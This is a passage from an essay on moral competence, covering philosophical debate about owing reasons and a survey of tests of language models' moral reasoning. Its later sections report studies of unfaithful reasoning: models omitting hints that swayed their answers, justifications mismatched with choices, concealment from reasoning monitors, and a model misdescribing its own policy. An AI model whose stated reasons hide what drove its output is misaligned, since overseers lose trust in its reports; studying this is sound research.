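Even when people think of their reasons afterwards, giving them may usefully affect what they think next, for example by exposing inconsistency. A verdict alone conflicts with very little, but once a person has given a reason for it, somebody can ask whether he accepts the same reason elsewhere. Royzman and colleagues provide some evidence that this works, since all 17 students admitted the conflict between what they believed and the reasons they had withdrawn. Two of the four students who had condemned Julie and Mark against their own principle also changed something when they saw the conflict.

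However, one of those two gave up her verdict and the other her principle. Either change removed the contradiction, so a person who notices one may well keep the mistaken belief and drop the correct one. McHugh and colleagues also point out that the interviewer put pressure on the students to appear consistent. They may have changed their answers to satisfy him without changing their minds.

Stating a reason also lets people correct it, including the person who gave it. In the study of three principles, one person who had judged pushing a man worse than dropping him by pulling a line admitted to having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". In 13% of the justifications for such pairs, people denied any moral difference between the stories. But Cushman and colleagues didn't ask them to judge new cases afterwards, so we don't know whether physical contact stopped influencing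 their judgments or they only rejected it as a reason.

The evidence that other people's objections lead to correction is weaker. Haidt's devil's advocate changed the verdicts of about one student in eight, while Royzman's changed none. But those students were defending a strong taboo, and people may listen more to objections about everyday matters such as household chores.

The best evidence is for commitment, meaning that people who give a reason tend to hold to it later. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the view they had argued for, then recalled having held it all along. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a much larger experiment of this kind, with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Having a choice made no detectable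 difference, but people who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's view than people who wrote about something neutral.

In 2018 Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to political questions to test how long the resulting changes in opinion last. They asked some participants only to confirm the altered answers and others to give arguments for them too. Both groups' opinions shifted towards the altered answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments.

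So a reason that played no part in a judgment can help to sustain the same judgment next time. This is equally true of bad reasons, since the researchers chose which way to push people's opinions. The experiments measured only what people said, but a made-up reason might also come to guide what they do. Suppose Marta returned the first wallet to impress her friend, but explained it by the owner's need. A week later, she may sincerely believe her explanation. If she then finds another wallet when she is alone, and returns it because she thinks the owner will need it, she will be acting on the reason she made up.

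## Whether people owe each other reasons

If Marta was wrong about why she returned the wallet, she did her friend no harm, because the friend was only curious. A mistake like this is more serious when the person asking was affected by what we did. Some philosophers think we owe such people reasons. If they are right, the ability to give reasons could be part of moral competence even if it never improved anyone's judgment, because giving reasons would itself be part of behaving well.

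### The blocked driveway

Cullity gives the example of a driver who has to block his neighbour's driveway in an emergency. The driver recognises the inconvenience to her, looks hard for a way to avoid it, gives her as much notice as he can, apologises and offers to compensate her. But he doesn't think to tell her why he is doing it. Cullity considers this an important defect, a failure of respect. The driver gives her interests their proper weight but doesn't treat himself as answerable to her.

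It seems to matter whether the driver thought the neighbour was entitled to know his reason, not just whether she knows it. Suppose his mother has collapsed and he is making room for an ambulance. If the neighbour hears this from the postman an hour later, she knows everything the driver could have told her, but she may still be hurt that he didn't tell her himself. If the ambulance is already outside her window, hardly anyone would mind his silence.

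Cullity derives this entitlement from what he calls accountability. People can respond to reasons, so those they affect may properly resent or thank them, whereas it makes no sense to resent a fallen tree. The question "Why did he do that to me?" underlies the neighbour's resentment, and by giving his reason the driver accepts that she may ask it. He owes her an answer even if it won't satisfy her, since she may be the one being unreasonable.

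One could object that the driver has already accepted a good deal of responsibility by apologising and offering money, which people seldom do unless they think they have something to answer for. But he might just be unloading a sofa, and without knowing his reason she can't tell whether the apology is good enough.

This argument for including reasons in competence covers only conduct that affects other people, so Tom owes his friend no explanation for returning the wallet. If he had kept her waiting in the rain for forty minutes while he took it back, he would owe her one, but he could simply say that he was returning a wallet. She would want to know what kept him, and would be unlikely to ask why lost property should be returned. People who can't explain their moral views can often still give the reasons they owe.

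### Whether somebody has to say it

Several philosophers have based theories on the idea that conduct must be justifiable to others. They disagree about whether a justification only has to exist, the agent must be able to give it, or someone must actually give it.

T. M. Scanlon requires the least of the agent. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes his formula that an act is wrong if any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would disallow it. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, applies this to promises. Everyone has strong reason to want to give and rely on assurances, and therefore to reject a principle that lets people break their word at will. Someone burdened by the duty to keep promises has a weaker complaint, because he can avoid it by not making any. Scanlon now somewhat regrets calling his theory "contractualism", because the name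 suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about what people have reason to accept or reject. Such facts can hold without anyone mentioning them, so a man who always keeps his word without knowing why it matters still acts rightly.

In 1982 Scanlon described the basic moral motive as a desire to be able to justify one's actions to others. This seems to require the ability to give reasons, but a person can have that desire and leave the justifying to someone else, just as a shopkeeper can want her accounts to be in order and leave it to her bookkeeper to show that they are. Scanlon also quotes John Rawls, who did require people to give reasons themselves. For Rawls, mutual respect means that "When called for, reasons are to be addressed to those concerned".

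Stephen Darwall thinks the root of Scanlon's theory is that we all have an equal standing to claim justifications from one another. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, he points out that giving someone reasons isn't enough to justify oneself to her. If a friend planning a holiday asks about yours, you might tell her why you were pleased with your choice to camp at Kookamanga State Park. You have given her your reasons but haven't justified your choice to her, since neither of you thinks she has any claim to a justification. Justifying yourself to someone means treating her as having the authority to demand a justification. Darwall says we respect this authority by seeing each other as people to whom we should be able to justify ourselves. So he expects people to be able to justify themselves, and presumably to do so when someone with the standing to ask does.

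The German philosopher Rainer Forst makes this standing into a basic right, the right to justification. The reasons must be reciprocal, so the driver can't claim a liberty to block driveways that he would refuse his neighbour. They must also be general, so he can't leave out the family at number 14, who are also stuck. A right to justification has little effect unless someone has a duty to provide one, and Forst regards practical reason as the capacity to answer practical questions with justifying reasons. Of these philosophers, he comes closest to making the ability to give reasons part of moral competence.

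Forst's teacher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion settled by argument and not by pressure. He wanted the discussion to actually take place, because a person who imagines it alone can easily mistake his own interests for everybody's. So Habermas requires people to exchange reasons about norms, but not about each action. A driver could follow a parking rule that his town had debated, even if he took no part in the debate. Scanlon doubts that discussion is fundamental, because he thinks Habermas's theory, like his own, ultimately rests on claims about reasons. If Scanlon is right, discussion is a good way to find out which norms are justifiable, but it doesn't make them justifiable.

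### Being answerable and being able to answer

Theories of responsibility need a similar distinction. Gary Watson, in a remark quoted in *Holding others responsible*, calls responsibility a relationship in which somebody "is responsible to others for something". But he also noticed that we judge the virtues and vices people's conduct reveals, which we can do without asking them for an explanation.

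David Shoemaker separates three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). An attitude is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is. She is answerable for it if others can ask for the reasons she thinks justify it, and accountable if they may hold it against her when she violates their demands. He gives the example of a woman who still loves her son even though he is a serial killer and she thinks he is worthless. Her love is attributable to her, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it.

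Smith (2012) replies in a paper with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She thinks the life the mother has shared with her son does give her reasons. A woman who gave him up for adoption at birth and never saw him again presumably wouldn't feel the same way.

Smith also rejects Shoemaker's distinction between answerability and accountability, which Shoemaker illustrates with two stories about a couple called George and Martha. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary despite her heavy hints that she would like something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes the stories to show two kinds of responsibility, but Smith thinks George is responsible in the same way in both and that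 the affairs are a much worse failing.

For Smith, a person is answerable for something if it makes sense to demand that he justify it. We can sensibly demand that a man justify his contempt for his colleagues, but not his height. He needn't have thought about his reasons at the time or remember them later, as long as he had them and we can reasonably expect him to defend them. Being answerable is therefore a position, like that of a defendant in a trial, and a person can be in it even if he answers very badly. But Smith's last condition still requires some ability, because we can't reasonably expect a defence from somebody who could never give one.

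### People who cannot explain themselves

Young children are the most familiar example. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, a thesis that Cullity helped to supervise, distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. Basic moral agents can act out of good or ill will, which requires only the ability to have desires about what others think or feel, as when a toddler wants his sister to stop crying. We can praise or blame them for what they do. Flexible moral agents can also guide themselves by moral reasons, justify their conduct and try to become better people. Nailer argues that justifying conduct requires the ability to think about moral reasons because nobody can communicate a reason without having it in mind, just as nobody can tell you there is milk in the fridge without thinking of the milk.

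Nailer tentatively dates basic agency to about 18 months, when children begin to pretend and to recognise themselves in mirrors, and flexible agency to no earlier than about three and a half, when they begin to understand that other people can have false beliefs. This roughly fits the finding that the German nursery children gave reasons more often at five than at three. But children can learn to say the words before they understand them. A small child may say "it was an accident" only because adults are less cross when he does.

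Nobody thinks a two-year-old disrespects his sister by not explaining why he took her spade. His mother answers for him ("He thought it was his") and expects him to explain himself in a few years. Some adults are not expected to learn to do this. Imagine that Agnes, who has a severe intellectual disability and speaks only a few words, lives in a care home. She takes a blanket from the back of Walter's chair and puts it over a woman who is shivering. Walter wants to know what she thinks she is doing, and she can't tell him.

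It seems obvious that Agnes did something kind and that the kindness was hers. Shoemaker can accept this because he allows that an act may be attributable to a person who isn't answerable for it. Nailer can call her a basic moral agent. Smith has more difficulty, because she holds that we apply words like "generous" and "cowardly" only to people we regard as answerable, and we can't reasonably expect Agnes to defend what she did. Smith might reply that it is the kind of act people can defend, whoever performs it, but then "answerable" describes the act more than it describes Agnes.

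If moral competence requires the ability to justify oneself, Agnes doesn't have it. Some philosophers will accept that, since they would say the same of a toddler. But it is an odd description of the only person in the room who noticed that a woman was cold. It would be more accurate to say that Agnes is good at one part of morality, seeing what people need, and not at another, dealing with claims like Walter's to his blanket.

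Agnes's inability to give reasons doesn't affect what others owe her. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon suggests that when someone can't understand questions of justification, we should ask what she could reasonably reject if she could understand them. Darwall allows that we can have obligations to beings even when it makes no sense to justify ourselves to them, and says that the rest of the moral community can hold people to those obligations. If the home moves Agnes to another room, it needs a reason that would still justify the move if she could challenge it.

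### Trying to answer

According to Cullity, respect requires accepting that people have the authority to ask for our reasons, and doing our best to answer. Someone who tries and fails has shown no disrespect, and his effort may deserve more praise than a fluent person's easy success. He also needn't state his reason if he can get the other person to appreciate it with a story or an analogy. If she doesn't understand, he may have to try again, but not indefinitely if she is being obtuse.

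By this standard Agnes may do quite well. If she takes Walter by the sleeve and puts his hand on the woman's cold fingers, she has given him about as good an answer as he could want. But if she has no idea that Walter is entitled to an answer, she lacks even the attitude that Cullity requires. It would still be wrong to call this disrespect, because she isn't refusing him anything. Cullity's requirement can apply only to people who can understand that others have a claim on them.

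The reply weakens the requirement considerably, from an ability to give reasons to a willingness to try. That willingness still makes a difference. One driver says, "It's my mother, she's, I can't," and waves at the house, while another tells his neighbour to mind her own business. Neither has explained himself, but only the second has insulted his neighbour. A confidence trickster can explain himself well but thinks he owes nobody an explanation. A language model can also produce explanations on request, but whether it can be answerable to anyone is a separate question.

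However, Cullity's reply shows only that people who try and fail aren't at fault, not that they're competent. A trainee surgeon who does her best and botches the operation may deserve no blame, but she isn't yet a competent surgeon. Cullity calls the ability to state one's reasons an ideal worth aspiring to, so a defender of the requirement can say that the tongue-tied driver is blameless but not fully competent.

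He has shown his neighbour respect, but she still doesn't know why her car is stuck. His sister could tell her in one sentence, as the toddler's mother did about the spade. Although someone else can give the explanation for him, the respect has to be his own, and he can show it without finding the right words. The argument from respect therefore supports making an attitude part of moral competence. It gives much less support to including articulacy, which is useful here mainly because there won't always be someone else to explain.

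Cullity also describes cases in which explaining oneself makes things worse, since an explanation is a separate action and can be bad even when the action it explains was good. There may be more urgent things to do, or nobody may need to be told. The explanation may be merely annoying, or it may be self-important, as when a man gives up his seat on a train and then tells the other passengers why. Cullity's most extreme example of self-praise is Stalin, who had a sentence added to his official biography saying that he never showed the slightest hint of vanity.

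So giving reasons well also requires judging who needs a reason and how much detail to give. The driver should tell his neighbour that his mother has collapsed. He should not go on to describe how he weighed the neighbour's convenience against his mother's life, because that would keep both women waiting.

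## How moral competence is tested in language models

The driver who blocked his neighbour's driveway did the right thing and struggled to explain it. Researchers usually worry about the opposite with language models, because a model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Joshua May, a philosopher who helped write the *Nature* paper on evaluating moral competence, told UAB that many people in recent studies preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. He objects that people who speak of "moral expertise" are presuming a capacity nobody yet has tests for.

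### Catching an imitation

Julia Haas and colleagues, who published that paper in February 2026, describe an obstacle they call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing it. Training text includes the standard test cases and philosophers' comments on them, so a good answer about Heinz and the drug may only reflect good answers already in print. Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, designed to make an imitation fail, and confirmatory tests, designed to find evidence that the relevant considerations shape a model's answers.

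An adversarial question has to be new, and its familiar features should suggest the wrong answer. *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's outline of a class that discusses the facsimile problem, gives a pair of cases about a married man who doesn't know he is infertile. In one, his father offers to help the couple have a child by sleeping with the man's wife, and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everybody knows and consents. In both cases, the child will be the husband's half-brother. A model that had only learned to link such family ties with incest would probably condemn both, while a model that responded to deceit and consent would treat them differently.

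Testers should also change facts that don't matter. May points out that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but can be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. If a model's verdict changes with the party but not with the day, that is some evidence that the verdict depends on the right facts. The format of the question shouldn't matter either, but Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

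A model could pass all of these tests by replying only "wrong" or "not wrong", without stating a reason, because Haas and colleagues require only that its outputs be based on the right considerations. We applied the same standard to Tom when we swapped the wallet for a hearing aid and asked what he would do. A model would fail if its verdicts changed with the day of the week, even if it wrote well about honesty.

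May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He and his co-authors also say that moral norms vary between cultures, a difficulty that even a clever test won't remove. They suggest an international effort to write separate tests for different cultures.

### What most tests have scored

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one of the papers scored the models' verdicts. Three-quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinions of people paid to fill in online surveys, although reasonable people disagree about many of the cases. Thirty-three papers asked models for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether a justification reflected how the model reached its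 verdict.

Almost all the papers also used cases in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. A typical case might be that Leo's car has been in a crash and he tells the buyer it hasn't. In a real sale, the crash might come up halfway through a long exchange about tyres, parking and when the buyer can collect the car. Snoswell and colleagues think that 99% of the work has been done before the model sees a case prepared in this way. They found only one paper that made models pick the relevant facts out of a raw stream of information, and three that tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information.

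Kilov, Lazar and others tried to do better in *Discerning What Matters*. They divided moral reasoning into five tasks:

1. Pick out the morally relevant features of a case.
2. Decide how much each feature matters.
3. Say why it matters.
4. Combine these reasons into an overall judgment.
5. Notice what further information would help.

In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public did this for 12 cases from published research. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers chose the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people compared answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its largest advantage was in picking out relevant features, where the estimates imply that judges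 would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, removing morally loaded language and leaving the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the models now did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the public's only about 41% of the time, Gemini's 45% and DeepSeek's 47%. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. But no model differed significantly from the public in explaining why the features mattered or drawing conclusions from them.

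We can't be sure that the missing signposts caused the drop. The cases in the second experiment were also new, so the models could no longer benefit from any that had appeared in their training data. The models were also compared with the best of several people, not with a single person, which makes their early success more impressive and their later failure less damning. Professional philosophers in the second experiment did no better than the public on any task. Either they have no special skill at this, or the judges, who came from the general public, couldn't recognise it.

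Developers have since released far more capable models than these six, so the result is better evidence about how to write a test than about what current models can do.

### Marking reasons against a list

*MoReBench* (2025), a set of tests by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores written reasoning on a much larger scale. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked, and in others an AI system has to act by itself. For each dilemma, fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for what a good analysis would contain or avoid. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

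Another language model then decides which criteria the analysis meets. The analysis earns points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids. Its score is the percentage of available points it earns.

One dilemma concerns an AI chess tutor that gives students instant feedback, which coaches fear will weaken the students' thinking. The table shows scores for two imaginary answers on a much shortened list of criteria. The first criterion comes from the researchers' discussion of the case, while the other three and all the weights are invented for illustration.

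| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links reliance on the tutor to weaker independent thinking, and so to worse tournament results | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names a benefit of instant feedback | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests a practical next step | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Advises hiding the coaches' worries from parents | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Answer A suggests trying the tutor for a month but doesn't identify the link, while Answer B identifies the link but makes no suggestion. Both earn three points for avoiding bad advice. In the real test, GPT-5-mini identified the link and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

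Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on half of the dilemmas. They mainly scored the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or a summary of it where the developer doesn't release the original. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but its results for individual models average 47.9%.) Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of the criteria about logic, although it was among the best models at mathematics and programming.

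A perfect score may be too much to expect, so these percentages may be better than they look. When the researchers asked experts to write analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, the best ones averaged only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55. The similar averages suggest that the criteria don't favour either side of a dilemma. The scores also mean that a philosopher can write a good analysis and still miss much of what other philosophers put on the list.

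Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues think this may be because smaller models write out more intermediate steps, while larger ones can do more of the reasoning without writing it down. If so, the test penalises models for reasoning silently. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families they compared.

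### Whether the models or the lists are at fault

Lazar, who worked on both of the sceptical papers above, has since argued that such results make models look worse than they are. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) note that the experts were asked to list everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had to write an analysis, which usually means leaving some considerations out. So they also gave models the experts' task.

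When asked to list the considerations in a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 84% and 89% of those in the experts' lists. Their ordinary analyses had scored between 68% and 72%. The models could therefore list many of the considerations that their analyses had left out.

However, a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, captured 81%, and few people would conclude that it is nearly as good at moral reasoning as Claude Opus 4.6. It may be easy to cover most of the experts' points with twenty or more general ones. For example, the point that an analysis should consider everyone affected is relevant to almost any dilemma.

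Zhu and Lazar also found more than twice as many considerations unique to the models' lists as unique to the experts'. But many of the models' unique items concerned how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts had slightly more unique items than the models about consequences, harms and benefits.

Zhu and Lazar also object to the wording of the criteria. The experts had instructions to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument, but Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% broke this rule. They had GPT-5.4 propose more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro check them, then scored the models' analyses again. The table shows six of the 13 models they tested.

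| Model | Released | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 75% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 73% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 72% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 70% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 70% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 63% | 84% |

The average over all 13 models rose from 71% to 89%. The two models that rewrote the criteria gained about as much as the rest, so the new criteria don't seem to favour them. Scores may have risen because the original criteria were unfairly narrow, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or because the new ones are too easy. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scores almost as high as the best models of early 2026. Scoring experts' own analyses with the new criteria would help. If the experts also reached about 90%, we would know that the test can no longer distinguish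 good reasoning from excellent reasoning.

Newer models do not clearly score higher than older ones on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since models improved greatly at mathematics and programming over the same period, either their moral reasoning has hardly changed or this kind of score doesn't reflect the change. Developers have released stronger models since Zhu and Lazar's paper appeared in June 2026, and these may do better.

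Zhu and Lazar grant that a model could do well at all this and still fail in a messy situation where it has to notice what matters for itself. They also say their results don't settle whether a model reaches its judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### A newcomer shut out of the debate

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tests what a model does rather than how it justifies itself. It examines whether a model can work out a group's norms from how the group treats people who break them.

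In one experiment, three agents, each run by a language model, debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them belong to a community with a norm, such as including a smiley in every message or beginning each message with the invented word "gramblix". The third is a newcomer that isn't told the norm. When it breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." When it complies, they share their answers and reasoning, which makes its own answers more accurate. Over 50 questions, the newcomer starts by watching and gradually participates more. The researchers made up 48 arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't already know them from training.

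A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave it an editor, a second model that rewrote its messages before they went out. They tried four kinds:

- One edited each message to resemble the community's messages.
- One first put the norm into words, then edited messages to comply with it.
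- One compared messages the community had accepted with messages it had rejected.
- One kept a record of what each of the other agents seemed to believe and expect.

The first kind of editor, which never stated a rule, did best on average, with messages that followed the norm about 61% of the time. The editor that put the norm into words did about as well on Gemma 4 31B (63%), but reached only 12% and 6% on two weaker models. Wynn and colleagues think this is because a model that describes the norm wrongly then edits its messages to fit the wrong description. Stating a rule therefore helped only if the model could state the right one.

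The researchers then gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced, such as always including a star. The newcomer was supposed to learn the norm and ignore the habits, but it copied both. The editors that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. Those that paid attention to rejections copied fewer, but still copied some. In one case the norm required only a lightning-bolt symbol, but the editor described it as also requiring a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It gave all four a purpose, such as using stars for secondary points in lists.

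Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which children did so less when copying put them at a disadvantage. To test whether models would too, they limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave community members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for its answer. Both the newcomer and its editor knew about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with nearly every editor, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, previously the strongest. Wynn and colleagues infer from these falls, which were largest for the editors that had copied most before, that the agents kept copying even when this was penalised. But a tight word limit and a transcript full of sonnets could also lower performance in other ways, so counting the copied habits directly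 would give better evidence.

The children may not be so different, either. Those who took turtles out of transparent objects kept copying useless steps after a firm warning not to. The editor that did best was instructed to make each message "consistent with the communication patterns" in the transcripts, so it was following instructions when it copied habits.

The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and most of the editors ran on small models too. Size seems to matter, since messages followed the norm 69% of the time when the editor ran on Gemma 4 31B and only about 35% with the two weaker models. A leading model might distinguish the norm from the habits much better.

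It is also unclear how much this test has to do with morality. The norms have no reason behind them, so a newcomer can learn only what the community enforces. This helps an agent work among strangers, and Wynn and colleagues call it normative competence, not moral competence. A newcomer that did perfectly on such a test among Huck's neighbours, who enforced a norm against helping slaves escape, would have learned to hand Jim over.

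### Marks for explanation

Wynn and colleagues' test gives no marks for explanations, while *MoReBench* scores only what a model writes. MINT, the research group of Kilov and Lazar, observes in *Language Model Moral Competence* that researchers have built their own definitions of moral competence into their tests and have therefore reached different conclusions about the models. A test that gives marks only for reasons, as Kohlberg's interviews did, can't help us decide whether competence requires the ability to give them.

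Snoswell and colleagues accept something close to the constitutive claim. They want a model to be reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. They include justification partly because people who know a model's reasons can predict what it will do in other cases, and partly because we show each other respect by justifying ourselves. They acknowledge that such predictions depend on the stated reasons being the real ones.

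Requiring a model to give reasons makes sense when the model gives advice. A woman who asks whether to move her father into a care home needs to know what to consider, and a bare "yes" would be poor advice even if it were right. The requirement makes less sense for a model that acts alone. If an agent that arranges deliveries comes across the new address of a woman hiding from her former husband, and he writes to ask for it, the agent must not reveal it. The agent's ability to write a good essay on privacy matters mainly as evidence of how it will act.

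Such essays may be a poor clue to how a model will behave. Snoswell and colleagues themselves say that language models understand moral concepts far better than they behave. Chiu and colleagues had models reason within five moral theories, and the models averaged about 65% when told to argue as followers of Kant or of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. A model that can do this can give reasons from both theories, but we can't tell from its arguments which of those reasons, if any, would affect its conduct.

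Researchers could give the same models two tests to measure how much scoring explanations affects the results. One test would use pairs of cases like the two about the infertile husband, with no marks for explanation, and the other would score written analyses in the usual way. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, scoring explanations would do little harm. If a model got the pairs right but wrote poor analyses, it would be in much the same position as Tom, and we could call it incompetent only by assuming that competence includes giving reasons.

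## Whether a model's stated reasons govern what it does

Nobody doubts Margot's conduct, though she could hardly say why she had rescued Jews. A language model can justify almost any answer, but it is unclear whether its justifications affect what it does.

### Lofty answers to six dilemmas

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug, a runaway trolley, and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. They posed each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned the reasoning in each of the more than 600 responses to one of Kohlberg's six stages. It placed 86% of them at stages 5 and 6, where people appeal to rights and principles. The researchers estimate that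 only about 20% of human reasoning reaches those stages.

Neither model size nor prompting made much difference. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. Answers averaged 5.20 when models were asked the plain question and 5.61 when they answered in the role of a philosopher, but this gap could be due to chance.

No human checked the stages the judge models assigned. The three judges gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they could still disagree about particular responses. The paper also reports that 14% of all responses fall below stage 5, which conflicts with its breakdown by model. There, only two of the 13 models produced any such responses, which would come to less than 2% of the total. By either figure, most responses use high-stage language.

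Each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and Kasat and colleagues infer that the models weren't reasoning about the problems. But a stage describes a kind of reason, and a lawyer who argues from rights in every case may still pay close attention to each one. The models' choices did depend on the problem, since they nearly always favoured breaking the rule in the trolley case and following it in the doctor's case.

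The researchers also looked for what they call moral decoupling, in which a model's choice doesn't match its justification. They assigned stages to the choices as well as the reasoning and compared the two. Overall, the stages were fairly closely associated (0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give a stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was smallest in two large models that their developers had trained to reason at length.

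Kasat and colleagues don't explain how they decided which stage a choice belongs to. In one of their charts, breaking the rule counts as the principled choice. If they measured decoupling that way, the result means little, since people at any of Kohlberg's stages can favor either choice. A model might argue that patients have a right to the truth and conclude that the doctor should follow the rule and tell him. That would count as a mismatch, although the reason supports the choice. The "choice" is also only a statement about what somebody in a story should do, so even if a model's choices always fitted its justifications, we still wouldn't know what the model itself would do.

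Kasat and colleagues propose an explanation they call "moral ventriloquism": human raters reward answers that mention dignity and universal rights, so models learn to talk that way without acquiring the reasoning that such talk normally expresses. They call this inference correlational because they compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides the feedback they received. Testing it would require training the same model with and without that feedback. They also admit a possible circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what raters reward.

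As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which presumably received less moral feedback. They report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored at lower stages. But it averaged 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models, so this check gives their explanation little support.

### Changing an input

We can learn more about what produced an answer by changing the question. Suppose a model answers that a nurse should report a colleague's mistake because patients' safety comes first. A researcher adds the sentence "A professor of ethics thinks she shouldn't" and asks again from scratch. If the model now consistently answers no, the added sentence changed the answer. If its new explanation mentions only loyalty among colleagues, it omits that influence. Researchers use tests like this to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated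 reasons match what produced its output.

Nisbett and Wilson ran a similar experiment on shoppers choosing stockings, but models are easier to study than people. A researcher can ask the same model both versions of a question a thousand times, and it won't remember one version when answering the other. The researcher can therefore find out what influenced that particular model, whereas experiments on people usually have to compare groups.

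Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, so even reasoning that comes first can omit an influence on the answer. The questions mostly concerned factual knowledge, and both models date from early 2025, so newer models answering moral questions may mention such influences more or less often.

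A model that doesn't mention the professor may still describe its other considerations accurately, but its reasoning will mislead anyone who reads it to find out whether professors sway the model.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete a task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models have much more trouble concealing what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. This is less reassuring about everyday moral questions, because a model can recommend returning a wallet without writing any steps first. The reasons it writes may have played no part in the recommendation.

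### Making words and conduct agree

We may also want a model to describe its conduct in general. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. The model replied that it doesn't respond to them, but it complied when they asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

Their method, Self-CTRL, trains a model to be consistent. The model describes its general policy and responds to a particular request separately, without seeing its other answer. A judge scores how well the description predicts the response, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The training minimises this quantity:

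λ × (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) × (explanation loss)

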